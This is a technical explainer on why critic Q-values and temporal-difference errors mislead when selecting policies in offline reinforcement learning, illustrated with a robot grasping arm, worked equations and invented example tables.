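# Why Q-values and temporal-difference errors mislead when choosing policies in offline reinforcement learning

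## What would a validation metric for offline reinforcement learning have to do?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Ordinarily the program learns by trial and error in its environment. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of logged experience and has no further contact with its environment until it is deployed. This is useful in fields such as medicine and robotics, where a half-trained program can injure a patient or break a machine. But by the end of training, the same log has produced dozens or hundreds of programs, and somebody must pick one without trying them out.

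### A robot arm and its log

Our example is a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin. For *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) collected more than 580,000 grasp attempts on seven such arms. At first, a crude hand-written script controlled the arms and succeeded in roughly 15 to 30% of attempts. A learned controller replaced the script once it could succeed in 50%.

The *state* $s$ is the information available at one step, which here consists of an image from a camera over the arm's shoulder, the gripper's height, and whether the gripper is open. The *action* $a$ is a small movement and rotation of the gripper, perhaps with a command to open, close or stop. The *reward* $r$ is 1 if the attempt ends with an object in the gripper above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the policy or mixture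 of policies that produced the log, in this case the script and the earlier learned controllers. The log is a long list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.

A policy's *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ an arm that lifts an object on its fifth step earns $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and one that needs ten steps earns about 0.39. The *Q-function* of a policy gives the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

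$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Nobody knows this function for a real robot. Training produces an estimate of it, called a *critic* and written $Q$ without the superscript. The critic's outputs are called *Q-values*.

### Two regressions and three errors

The true Q-function obeys the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next action, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma Q^{\pi}(s',a')]$. Two standard methods turn this equation into a series of ordinary regressions. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, wrote both down in terms of costs; the versions here use rewards. Each method starts from an arbitrary critic $Q_0$. In round $k$ it computes a target $y_i$ for every logged transition. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) uses

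$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a} Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a)$$

and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, \pi(s'_i)).$$

Both then fit the next critic to the targets in the same way:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

FQI and FQE differ only in the next action they plug in. FQI uses the action with the highest Q-value, so it produces a new policy that always takes that action. FQE estimates the value of one fixed policy by using the action that policy would take. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained their arm with a close relative of FQI. Because gripper movements are continuous, they approximated the maximum by sampling 64 movements, keeping the best 6, and sampling 64 more around those.

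Both methods rely on *bootstrapping*, which means that the critic's training target includes its own estimate for the next state. The next action may not appear in the log, so the critic may have to estimate the value of a movement that no arm ever made.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, define three kinds of error for such a critic. The *temporal-difference (TD) error* belongs to a single logged transition, with $a'$ the policy's action in the next state:

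$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The *Bellman error* is its average over everything that can happen after $s$ and $a$:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big]$$

The *value error* is the distance from the truth:

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose the gripper closes on a mug, with no reward yet, and the critic's value for that action is 0.45. Half the time the mug then sits firmly and the next Q-value is 0.8; half the time it slips and the next Q-value is 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two targets are 0.72 and 0.18, so the TD errors are −0.27 and +0.27. They average to a Bellman error of zero, so the critic is consistent with itself at this point. If the policy earns only 0.30 from here, the value error is 0.15, but it cannot be detected from the log. A critic can therefore be self-consistent and still inaccurate. The arm's owner wants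 to know whether the policy grasps well, which neither the Bellman error nor the value error quite measures.

### Many policies from one log

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the network size, learning rate or discount factor. They can have a large effect on how well the trained policy performs. Kalashnikov and colleagues retrained their system several times on the same 580,000 grasps, for 2.5 million steps each time, and tested the results on real robot arms. With only the camera image as the state and a discount of 0.9, the arm succeeded in 53% of attempts. Lowering the discount to 0.7 reduced the success rate to 28%. Adding the gripper's status and height to the state instead raised it from 53% to 70%.

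The pattern also holds for many tasks other than grasping. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms (some of them pure imitation methods) on 114 datasets. They compared how much results varied between hyperparameter settings and between random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a run. Results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% with outliers removed. No algorithm was best on every dataset, and tuning often changed which one performed best. When to stop training is another choice, because each run produces a series of checkpoints, which are snapshots of the policy at successive stages. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, tracked four offline algorithms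 across checkpoints on simulated control tasks and found that their behavior varied greatly between tasks.

Omi and colleagues also found that among the best quarter of settings, the differences shrank to about the size of the differences between seeds. Most of the benefit of choosing well therefore comes from avoiding the lower-ranked settings. They add that for very large models, training many candidates may itself be the bottleneck, in which case choosing among them matters less. It still matters a good deal for a robot arm or a hospital ward, where trials are the bottleneck.

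### The missing label

Choosing between models is routine in supervised learning. To compare image classifiers, you set aside some labelled pictures, run every classifier on them and count the mistakes. The held-out label is what the classifier should predict.

A held-out grasp transition contains an image, a movement, a reward and the next image, but not the true Q-value. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, a 2023 paper on choosing among critics, treats these unknown targets as the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning. In October 2026, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) still described the central obstacle as the inability to check a critic's estimation error directly from held-out transitions.

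The log records whether each attempt lifted something, but those returns are the behaviour policy's. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in sepsis treatment, where the new policy may choose a different action from the same state and the record holds only what followed the old one. Importance sampling tries to correct for this by reweighting the logged episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. But if the new policy always picks a single action in each state, an episode gets zero weight as soon as the logged action differs at one step. With continuous gripper movements and attempts of up to twenty steps, that leaves almost no episodes with any weight. Tang and Wiens still recommend splitting the log into training and validation parts, which guards against critics that have memorised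 their training data. The validation part still lacks the new policy's returns, so a validation metric has to use a substitute for them.

The remaining option is to run every candidate. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this undermines the main aim of learning offline. In a hospital, it would mean testing every policy on patients. With robots, it could take a very large number of trials. In one of their tests, Kalashnikov and colleagues gave a policy 102 attempts on each of seven arms, 714 in all. Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of their simulated tasks. Testing that many grasping policies in the same way would take about 183,000 real grasps, nearly a third as many as in the whole training log.

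### Two tempting rules

Training supplies two numbers free of charge, and each suggests a rule.

Selecting the Q-function with the lowest TD error can pick the wrong one, although the rule resembles selection by validation loss. The regressions above reduce a squared gap of this kind, and anyone can recompute it on held-out transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues restate the standard result that the Bellman error is zero at every state and action exactly when the value error is. That result requires zero error everywhere, but a log covers only some states and actions, and a trained critic always has some error left. Random transitions add another problem, because squaring the mug's two TD errors stops them from cancelling. Van der Laan and colleagues call the rule a "tempting alternative" and show that with random transitions it can reject the true Q-function even when that function is among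 the candidates.

Choosing the policy with the highest Q-value targets the goal more directly. The *initial-state value*, which is the average of the critic's values for the policy's own actions in the starting states, estimates the policy's return. With a perfect critic it would equal the expected return, and no other metric would be needed. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, used a similar rule. It first chose settings by simulated performance and then, in search of a safer method, ranked its policies by their average critic value at the end of training. But critics tend to overestimate, and by different amounts for different policies, so the policy with the highest value may simply be the one whose critic overestimates most.

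Some settings in the grasping experiments also change the quantity that the critic estimates. A lift on the fifth step is worth 0.66 at a discount of 0.9 but 0.24 at 0.7. Kalashnikov and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.05 per step to encourage speed. Even a perfect critic would give the same grasps lower values under that penalty, yet the penalty raised the success rate from 53% to 63%. Q-values from such runs are comparable only after being re-estimated under the same reward and discount.

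### How to judge a metric

To test a metric, researchers train a set of candidate policies, run each one in the environment to measure its true return, compute the metric from the logged data alone, and compare its values with the true returns. Paine and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes, and Fu and colleagues ran each for at least 1,000. Researchers need these runs only to test the metric, which is meant to replace them in later use.

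The obvious comparison is the absolute error between estimate and return. It is the right one for off-policy evaluation, where the return itself is wanted. Selection needs less. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, observe that a metric for choosing among policies need only correlate with return. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the numbers and compares their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s place in the true order and its place in the metric's order, then for $n$ policies without ties

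$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation ranges from 1 when two rankings have the same order, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when one reverses the other. Low TD error should indicate a good policy, so if TD error were a successful metric, its correlation would be near −1 unless the researchers flipped the sign.

The second measure, *regret@k*, is the return lost by trying only the $k$ policies that the metric ranks highest and keeping the best of them. It equals the return of the best policy in the whole set minus the return of the one kept.

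Here are five invented grasping policies and three invented metrics, with success rate as the return.

| Policy | True return | Metric X | Metric Y | Metric Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.55 | 3.7 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.40 | 2.9 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| *Mean absolute error* | | 2.81 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| *Rank correlation* | | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
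| *Regret@1* | | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| *Regret@2* | | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Metric X gives impossible estimates of return, such as 4.1 when a grasp earns a reward of at most 1. But it ranks the best policy first and swaps only B and C, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Metric Y is never off by more than 0.22, yet using it to choose a policy would select D, which has half the success rate of A. Perfect estimates would rank the policies perfectly, but moderately good estimates guarantee very little about the ranking when the candidates' returns are close together.

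One measure of ranking is not enough. Metric Z ranks the best policy, A, last, and its rank correlation with the policies' true performance is zero. Yet choosing its top policy, B, loses only 0.10, because B is nearly as good as A. Metric Y has a higher rank correlation, but choosing its top policy loses four times as much. If we can test each metric's top two policies and keep the better one, Y's loss falls to zero because its top two include A, while Z's loss stays at 0.10.

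Both measures also depend on which candidate policies are compared. If half the policies are broken, a metric can reach a respectable correlation just by separating them from the rest, even if it can't order the good ones. A good ranking also isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a policy. Metric X ranks A first, but we can't use its value of 4.1 to decide whether A would beat the script that already runs the arm, whose success rate we can read from the log. That comparison needs an estimate of A's performance that is accurate in absolute terms.

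## Why do learned Q-values come out too high?

The return from any of the robot arm's grasps is at most 1, but a critic trained on the arm's log may assign a grasp a Q-value of 3 or 30. Offline training turns ordinary estimation errors, which would make some Q-values too high and others too low, into a mostly upward bias. This bias is larger for some policies than for others.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

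The target in fitted Q-iteration includes the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. Suppose ten gripper movements are equally good and the critic's estimate for each is off by a random amount. The highest of the ten estimates is almost certainly too high, which makes the target too high even though the ten errors average to zero.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large this effect can be. They assume $m$ actions with the same true value and independent errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The highest of $m$ such errors lies, on average, a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the way from the bottom of that range to the top:

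$$-\epsilon + 2\epsilon\,\frac{m}{m+1} = \epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The target discounts the next state's value once, so each backup (one update of a Q-value towards its target) adds a bias of

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

For ten actions, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is about 0.81. It is zero when there is only one action, because there is nothing to maximise over.

The next round of regression starts from the inflated values, so its targets contain the old bias, discounted, plus another 0.81. If this recurs at every backup, the total bias $B$ reaches about 8 after ten rounds and 51 after a hundred, and it settles where $B = 0.81 + 0.99B$, which gives $B \approx 81$. At the arm's discount of 0.9, the same noise would add up to only about 7.4, so raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bias about elevenfold.

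These totals are worst cases because they assume all actions are equally good and new errors appear in every round. If one action is clearly better than the rest, the noise rarely changes which estimate is highest. Thrun and Schwartz expect the bias to be near its limit in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and near zero in games with few good moves. Small gripper movements look more like navigation. In one of their simulations, where a robot drove to a goal, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

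The errors need not be random either. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound that holds for errors from any source. If all $m$ actions have the same true value, and the estimates average to that value but have a mean squared error of $C$, then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.3, that is 0.1. They also trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, on six Atari games, and its values consistently ended up higher than the discounted returns that its best policies earned. In two games where the values grew extreme, the scores dropped as the overestimation began.

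### Actions missing from the log

DQN plays the game while it learns. If it overestimates an action's value, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. An offline critic can't test its estimates this way. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call its mistakes about unfamiliar actions *extrapolation error*. They note that this error is not necessarily positive, but maximisation favours actions whose values are overestimated, and without new data nothing corrects those estimates.

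One experiment isolated this effect by training two copies of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot. One copy controlled the robot and stored its experience. The other learned at the same time from the same stored transitions but never acted. The passive copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active copy's stayed stable. Since the algorithm and the data were identical, the difference came from which copy had chosen the actions. When the active copy overvalued an action, it tried that action, and the stored result helped correct the estimate. The passive copy could not test the actions it overvalued, so its errors were not corrected in this way.

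More data of the same kind may not correct the overestimation. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on logs of expert behaviour from a simulated running robot. The resulting policies had negative returns but enormous Q-values, and enlarging the log did not close the gap between the two. Even a long expert log contains few examples of what happens after a bad movement.

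### How the error reaches the starting state

Even if only a few late actions are overrated, bootstrapping carries the error back to the states before them. Kumar and colleagues describe the process with an inequality. Let $e_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the critic in round $k$ and the Q-function of the best possible policy, and let $b_k(s,a)$ be the error that the regression in round $k$ adds. Then

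$$e_k(s,a) \le b_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} e_{k-1}(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum covers all next actions, but the regression trains only on actions in the log, so it never directly reduces the error on the others.

Suppose that, just before the end of an attempt, the critic gives a value of 3 to a twist of the gripper that isn't in the log. With a discount of 0.9, the logged movement one step earlier has a target of 2.7, and the movement before that has a target of 2.43. Five steps back, the target is 1.77, still above anything a grasp can earn. All of these earlier movements are in the log, and the critic may fit their targets perfectly. The initial-state value, which the selection rule uses, is therefore affected by an error made several steps later.

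In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) derive a similar recursion, in which the bias at one state and action includes the discounted bias at the next state and action. Newer algorithms still have this problem.

### A policy trained to climb its critic

With continuous actions, most algorithms replace the explicit maximum with a second network, the *actor*, which is the policy. Training adjusts the actor to raise the average of $Q(s, \pi(s))$ over the logged states. The adjustment depends only on the slope of the critic, so if Q-values keep rising beyond the edge of the logged movements, training shifts the actor in that direction, whether or not the true return rises too.

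The critic's next targets then use the actor's new actions, which the log covers even less well. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loop in which critic errors and actor updates amplify each other. Fujimoto and colleagues saw an extreme case in 2018 when they trained DDPG on a million transitions from an expert. The actor soon switched from the expert's actions to others to which the critic assigned higher values. The values diverged, and DDPG failed to learn the task.

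The problem is less severe when the log covers a broad range of actions. When Kumar and colleagues used data from a policy that acted at random, an unmodified algorithm often did well. A random policy is equally likely to take every action, so the actor has fewer chances to choose actions missing from the log. The grasping log came from a mix of controllers, and its coverage is somewhere between narrow and broad.

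Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, measured critic error as actions moved away from the logged ones. They used 128 held-out states and actions from a simulated robot-arm puzzle, and blended each logged action with a random one in six proportions, from entirely logged to entirely random. The robot took each blended action, and the trained policy then finished the episode. They compared the average return over 64 attempts per blend with the critic's estimate.

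Each run had two critics. Across the six blends, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the absolute error, which means one neighbouring pair was out of order. The share of predicted returns above the 95th percentile of the logged returns had a rank correlation of 0.886 with the error. Both figures relate error to a warning sign rather than to distance itself, and they rest on six averages from a single task. Still, they suggest that two critics disagree most about the actions on which both are least reliable, which is useful to know when no true returns are available.

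*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares the gap between the learned and behaviour policies with the critic's training loss. It argues that a larger gap can raise the lowest loss the critic can reach. But training loss measures how consistent the critic's estimates are with each other, so this is only weak evidence about value error.

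### Why the ranking suffers

Overestimation does not always do harm. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, if every action's value were too high by the same amount, the best action would still have the highest value. Likewise, adding 5 to the initial-state value of every candidate policy would not change the ranking.

But the candidates in an offline search come from different runs, and the steps above give each run its own bias. A higher discount factor compounds more of the bias, and a looser constraint lets the actor choose actions further from the logged data. Network size, learning rate and stopping time all affect how the critic extrapolates. The bias also tends to be largest for the policies that have moved furthest from the data, and the log provides the least information about those policies' returns. A later section reports Paine and colleagues' measurements of overestimation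 in three training algorithms.

Choosing the training run with the highest Q-value takes another maximum over noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz worked out the resulting bias for actions, and the same arithmetic applies to whole training runs. Suppose ten policies are equally good and their estimated returns have independent errors distributed uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The highest estimate is then too high by $0.82\epsilon$ on average, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. With 256 policies, the excess is $0.99\epsilon$. Training more candidates therefore tends to raise the highest Q-value even if none of the new policies is better.

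Here are five invented grasping runs. Bias is the systematic effect of a run's settings, and noise is the random variation due to its seed.

| Run | True return | Bias | Noise | Initial-state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, closest to the log | 0.62 | +0.05 | −0.03 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.58 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.15 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +0.30 | +0.02 | 0.73 |
| 5, furthest from the log | 0.25 | +0.55 | +0.06 | 0.86 |

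Run 5 has the highest initial-state value but is the worst policy. Choosing it gives a true return 0.37 lower than choosing run 1, and the rank correlation between value and true return is −0.7. None of the five values exceeds 1, so none looks impossible.

Most of the loss comes from bias that differs between runs. If every run had the average bias of 0.23 and kept its own noise, run 2 would rank first, and choosing it would lose only 0.04. If the noise were removed but each run kept its own bias, run 5 would still rank first. Averaging several seeds per setting would therefore remove the noise but not the differences in bias.

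A policy has to depart from the behaviour policy to improve on it, so runs far from the logged data are not always bad. A critic may give such a policy a high value because it really is better or because the critic overestimates it, and the Q-value alone is not enough to tell which. When the logged data covers all the candidates well, their biases may be similar enough for Q-values to rank them sensibly.

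### What the remedies do to the bias

Most offline algorithms contain some defence against overestimation. These defences improve the policies, but they also change what a Q-value means.

*Double Q-learning* separates choosing an action from valuing it. In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed training two critics, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and using one to value the action that the other ranks highest:

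$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_a Q_A(s',a)\big)$$

If $Q_A$ overrates an action by chance, $Q_B$ probably does not, so the upward bias shrinks and can become negative. On the Atari games, a version of this method brought the estimates much closer to the true returns. But the method depends on the two critics making different mistakes. Critics trained on the same log are missing data on the same actions, and both may extrapolate values for them that are too high.

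Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), proposed by Fujimoto and colleagues in 2018, takes the maximum only over actions similar to those in the log. A generative model trained on the log produces candidate actions for the current state, a second network adjusts them slightly, and BCQ picks the one the critic rates highest. BCQ imitates the log when it uses one candidate without adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. Its targets also give extra weight to the lower of two critics' estimates. On the one-legged robot, BCQ's value estimates stayed stable on the same logs that had made DDPG's diverge.

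Kumar and colleagues consider BCQ too strict, because a policy that must resemble a nearly random behaviour policy will also act almost at random. Their method, BEAR, lets the new policy choose freely among the actions that the behaviour policy takes reasonably often. They also plotted Q-values minus the returns that the policies earned. On a simulated walking robot, BCQ's values drifted far below its returns, while BEAR's drifted less. Choosing between the two by Q-value on that robot would have penalised BCQ for its critic's drift, however well its policy performed.

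Implicit Q-learning (IQL) goes further and never uses an unlogged action in a training target, which removes the error from unlogged actions during training. It replaces the maximum in the target with a separate value for each state, fitted to the upper part of the range of Q-values that the critic assigns to logged actions. The policy then imitates the logged actions, with more weight on the better ones, which is why *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) classes IQL with the methods that keep a policy close to the data. A setting between 0.5 and 1 determines how far up the range the state value sits. Raising this setting raises the Q-values, so runs with different settings are again hard to compare.

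### Q-values under a pessimism penalty

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lowers the critic's Q-values without restricting the choice of actions. It adds a term with weight $\alpha$ to the critic's training loss. As *RankQ* (2026) describes it, this term penalises the Q-values of the policy's actions so that they fall below those of the logged actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the policy's expected value under the resulting critic is a lower bound on its true value. This bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the Q-value of an individual logged action can still be too high.

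How much lower the value comes out is easiest to see with a separate table entry for every state and action. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the new policy takes the action and $\beta(a|s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes it. Minimising half the squared error plus the penalty then gives

$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[y] - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

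Actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one lose value, and the others gain some. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the deduction is

$$\alpha \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s) - \beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\beta(a|s)}.$$

The sum is the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it as the gap between CQL's value and the expected one when there is no approximation error.

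Suppose the old script pushes the gripper straight down 80% of the time and tilts it 20% of the time, and a new policy does the reverse. The divergence between them is 2.25. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every backup deducts 0.225 from the new policy's value; with $\alpha = 0.01$, it deducts 0.0225. If the same situation recurs at every step and the discount is 0.9, the total deductions approach 2.25 and 0.225. The policy's true return is the same in both cases, but its learned value differs by about 2 because of $\alpha$, a setting in the training loss.

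A search over penalty strengths that selects the highest Q-value will therefore tend to choose the weakest penalty. This is an inference from how the penalty works, and real runs are more complicated. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the logged data, which shrinks the divergence and offsets part of the deduction. But a weak penalty leaves more of the ordinary overestimation in place, which also favors the weakest penalty.

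*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that too large a penalty may also lower all Q-values and compress their range, making the critic worse at distinguishing well-supported actions from poorly supported ones. The $\alpha$ that kept policies closest to the logged data did not necessarily give the highest success rate. For critics that predict a whole distribution of returns, *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in which an established penalty underestimates every part of the distribution uniformly.

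Li and colleagues varied a different form of pessimism, which gives high predicted returns less weight in the training targets. On their puzzle task, raising its strength from 0 to 0.6 reduced overestimation from 0.380 to 0.105, on a scale where 1 is roughly the spread of returns in the log. The success rate went from 49% with no pessimism to 50.5% at a strength of 0.1, then fell to 45.5% at 0.3 and 36.5% at 0.6. They did not test selection by Q-value. If the run without pessimism had the highest Q-values, as the argument above suggests, choosing it would have given a success rate only 1.5 percentage points below the best, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Choosing the setting with the least overestimation would have given the lowest success rate of the four.

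## Why can a low temporal-difference error hide a wrong value function?

A critic can have almost no TD error on the logged data while its values are far from the returns that the policy earns. Choosing the training run with the lowest TD error can therefore mislead, even though it seems safer than choosing the one with the highest Q-value, because inflating a critic's values does not lower its error.

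### What the training loss measures

The loss reported during training usually differs from the TD error of the finished critic. In round $k$ of fitted Q-iteration, the regression fits $Q_k$ to fixed targets computed from the previous critic, $Q_{k-1}$. Deep-learning versions compute the targets from a slightly older, frozen copy of the network. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, plain Q-learning similarly treats the target as a constant within each update, even though the target depends on the parameters being adjusted, so the update is not true gradient descent on the squared error.

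*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* therefore distinguishes two errors. The *fixed-target* error compares the new critic with the backup of the old one, where a backup is the expected reward plus the discounted next value:

$$Q_k(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

The *variable-target* error compares the new critic with its own backup:

$$Q_k(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\big]$$

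Suppose a logged gripper movement earns no reward and always leads to the same next state, which the frozen critic values at 3. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 2.7. The new critic fits it exactly, so the training loss on this transition is zero. But fitting other transitions has raised the new critic's value for the next state to 3.4, so its own target is now 3.06 and its TD error is −0.36. Since no grasp can return more than 1, the value error of its 2.7 estimate is at least 1.7.

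The frozen target does no harm during training, because every function that the regression considers in one round is fitted to the same targets. It becomes a problem when someone compares runs, since each run has generated its own targets. One could add up a run's losses on held-out transitions over all its rounds. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* shows that the sum of the true squared fixed-target errors does limit how wrong the final critic can be. But the sum computed from the log also includes the random spread of the targets, so a run with no fixed-target error can score badly. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same objection to choosing between classes of critic by this loss, because the choice favours classes whose regression targets vary little.

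### Random outcomes reward flat values

The same spread affects the TD error itself. Fix a state and action, and write $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ for the target and $\bar{y}$ for its average over everything that can happen next. The Bellman error is $\epsilon = Q(s,a) - \bar{y}$, so the TD error on one transition is

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - y = \epsilon - (y - \bar{y}).$$

Squaring gives

$$\delta^2 = \epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon\,(y - \bar{y}) + (y - \bar{y})^2.$$

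The middle term averages to zero, because $y$ lies above and below its own mean by equal amounts. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \epsilon^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

In the slipping mug example, the TD errors were −0.27 and +0.27. The average squared TD error is 0.073, all of which is variance because the squared Bellman error is zero.

If the reward does not vary, the variance term is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's estimated value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result in this form for a version of the Bellman equation with a softened maximum. The term depends on how much the critic's own values differ between the possible next states, so a critic that assigns similar values to good and bad outcomes gets a smaller penalty.

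A two-step episode without discounting shows how large the effect can be. The start state leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The episode then ends with a reward of 10 from the good state or 0 from the bad one. The table compares the true values with those of two wrong critics.

| | True values | Flattened critic | Constant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of start state | 5 | 5 | 5 |
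| Value of good state | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Value of bad state | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| *Squared TD error, first step* | 25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| *Squared TD error, second step* | 0 | 6.25 | 25 |
| *Total per episode* | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

With the true values, the first step has an error of 5 whichever state comes next, which is 25 when squared. The flattened critic halves that error to 2.5 but is wrong by 2.5 on the second step, so its total squared error is 12.5, half that of the true values. The constant critic, which gives a certain win and a certain loss the same value, ties with the true values at 25. These totals are exact averages, so a larger log or a separate validation set would estimate them more precisely without changing the ranking.

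*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why noisy labels do not cause this problem in supervised learning. The squared error of an ordinary regression also splits into a part due to the model and a part due to noise in the labels. The noise part is the same for every model, so it raises every validation loss equally and does not change the models' ranking. In reinforcement learning, the critic helps to make its own labels, so the noise differs from one critic to the next.

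### Why one next state is not enough

To remove the variance, one needs two independent outcomes from the same state and action. Call their TD errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Independence means that the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_1 \delta_2] = \mathbb{E}[\delta_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_2] = \epsilon^2$$

With the mug, the two TD errors have the same sign half the time and opposite signs otherwise, so their product is +0.073 or −0.073 with equal chance and averages to zero, the correct answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* credits the idea to Leemon Baird, who proposed it in 1995, and notes that it works only in a simulator. A real arm would have to put the mug back exactly where it was and close the gripper in exactly the same way, and a log of camera images almost never contains the same state and action twice.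 This difficulty is called the *double-sampling problem*. One way around it is to estimate the average target with an additional regression, which a later section examines.

Randomness here includes anything the state leaves out. Suppose wet mugs always slip and dry ones never do, but the camera cannot show which is which. The physics is predictable, but the log looks the same as if mugs slipped at random. Even a simulator may not help, because restoring the scene exactly also restores the water. Both samples then end the same way, so the product of their TD errors is just the squared TD error. Fujimoto and colleagues add that when the critic receives the same input for different situations, in some cases no amount of data can determine the Bellman error.

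*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* reports an experiment on how the variance affects selection, using a task with adjustable noise, four state variables and two actions. The 30 candidates always included the true Q-function of the best policy, but selection by squared TD error on held-out data deteriorated quickly as the noise increased. The same selection rule did well on a simulated bicycle-balancing task, where outcomes are nearly predictable, and much worse on a noisy mobile-health task. This comparison is weaker evidence because the health task also had far less data, with 30 episodes of 25 steps compared with 240 episodes of 500 steps for the bicycle.

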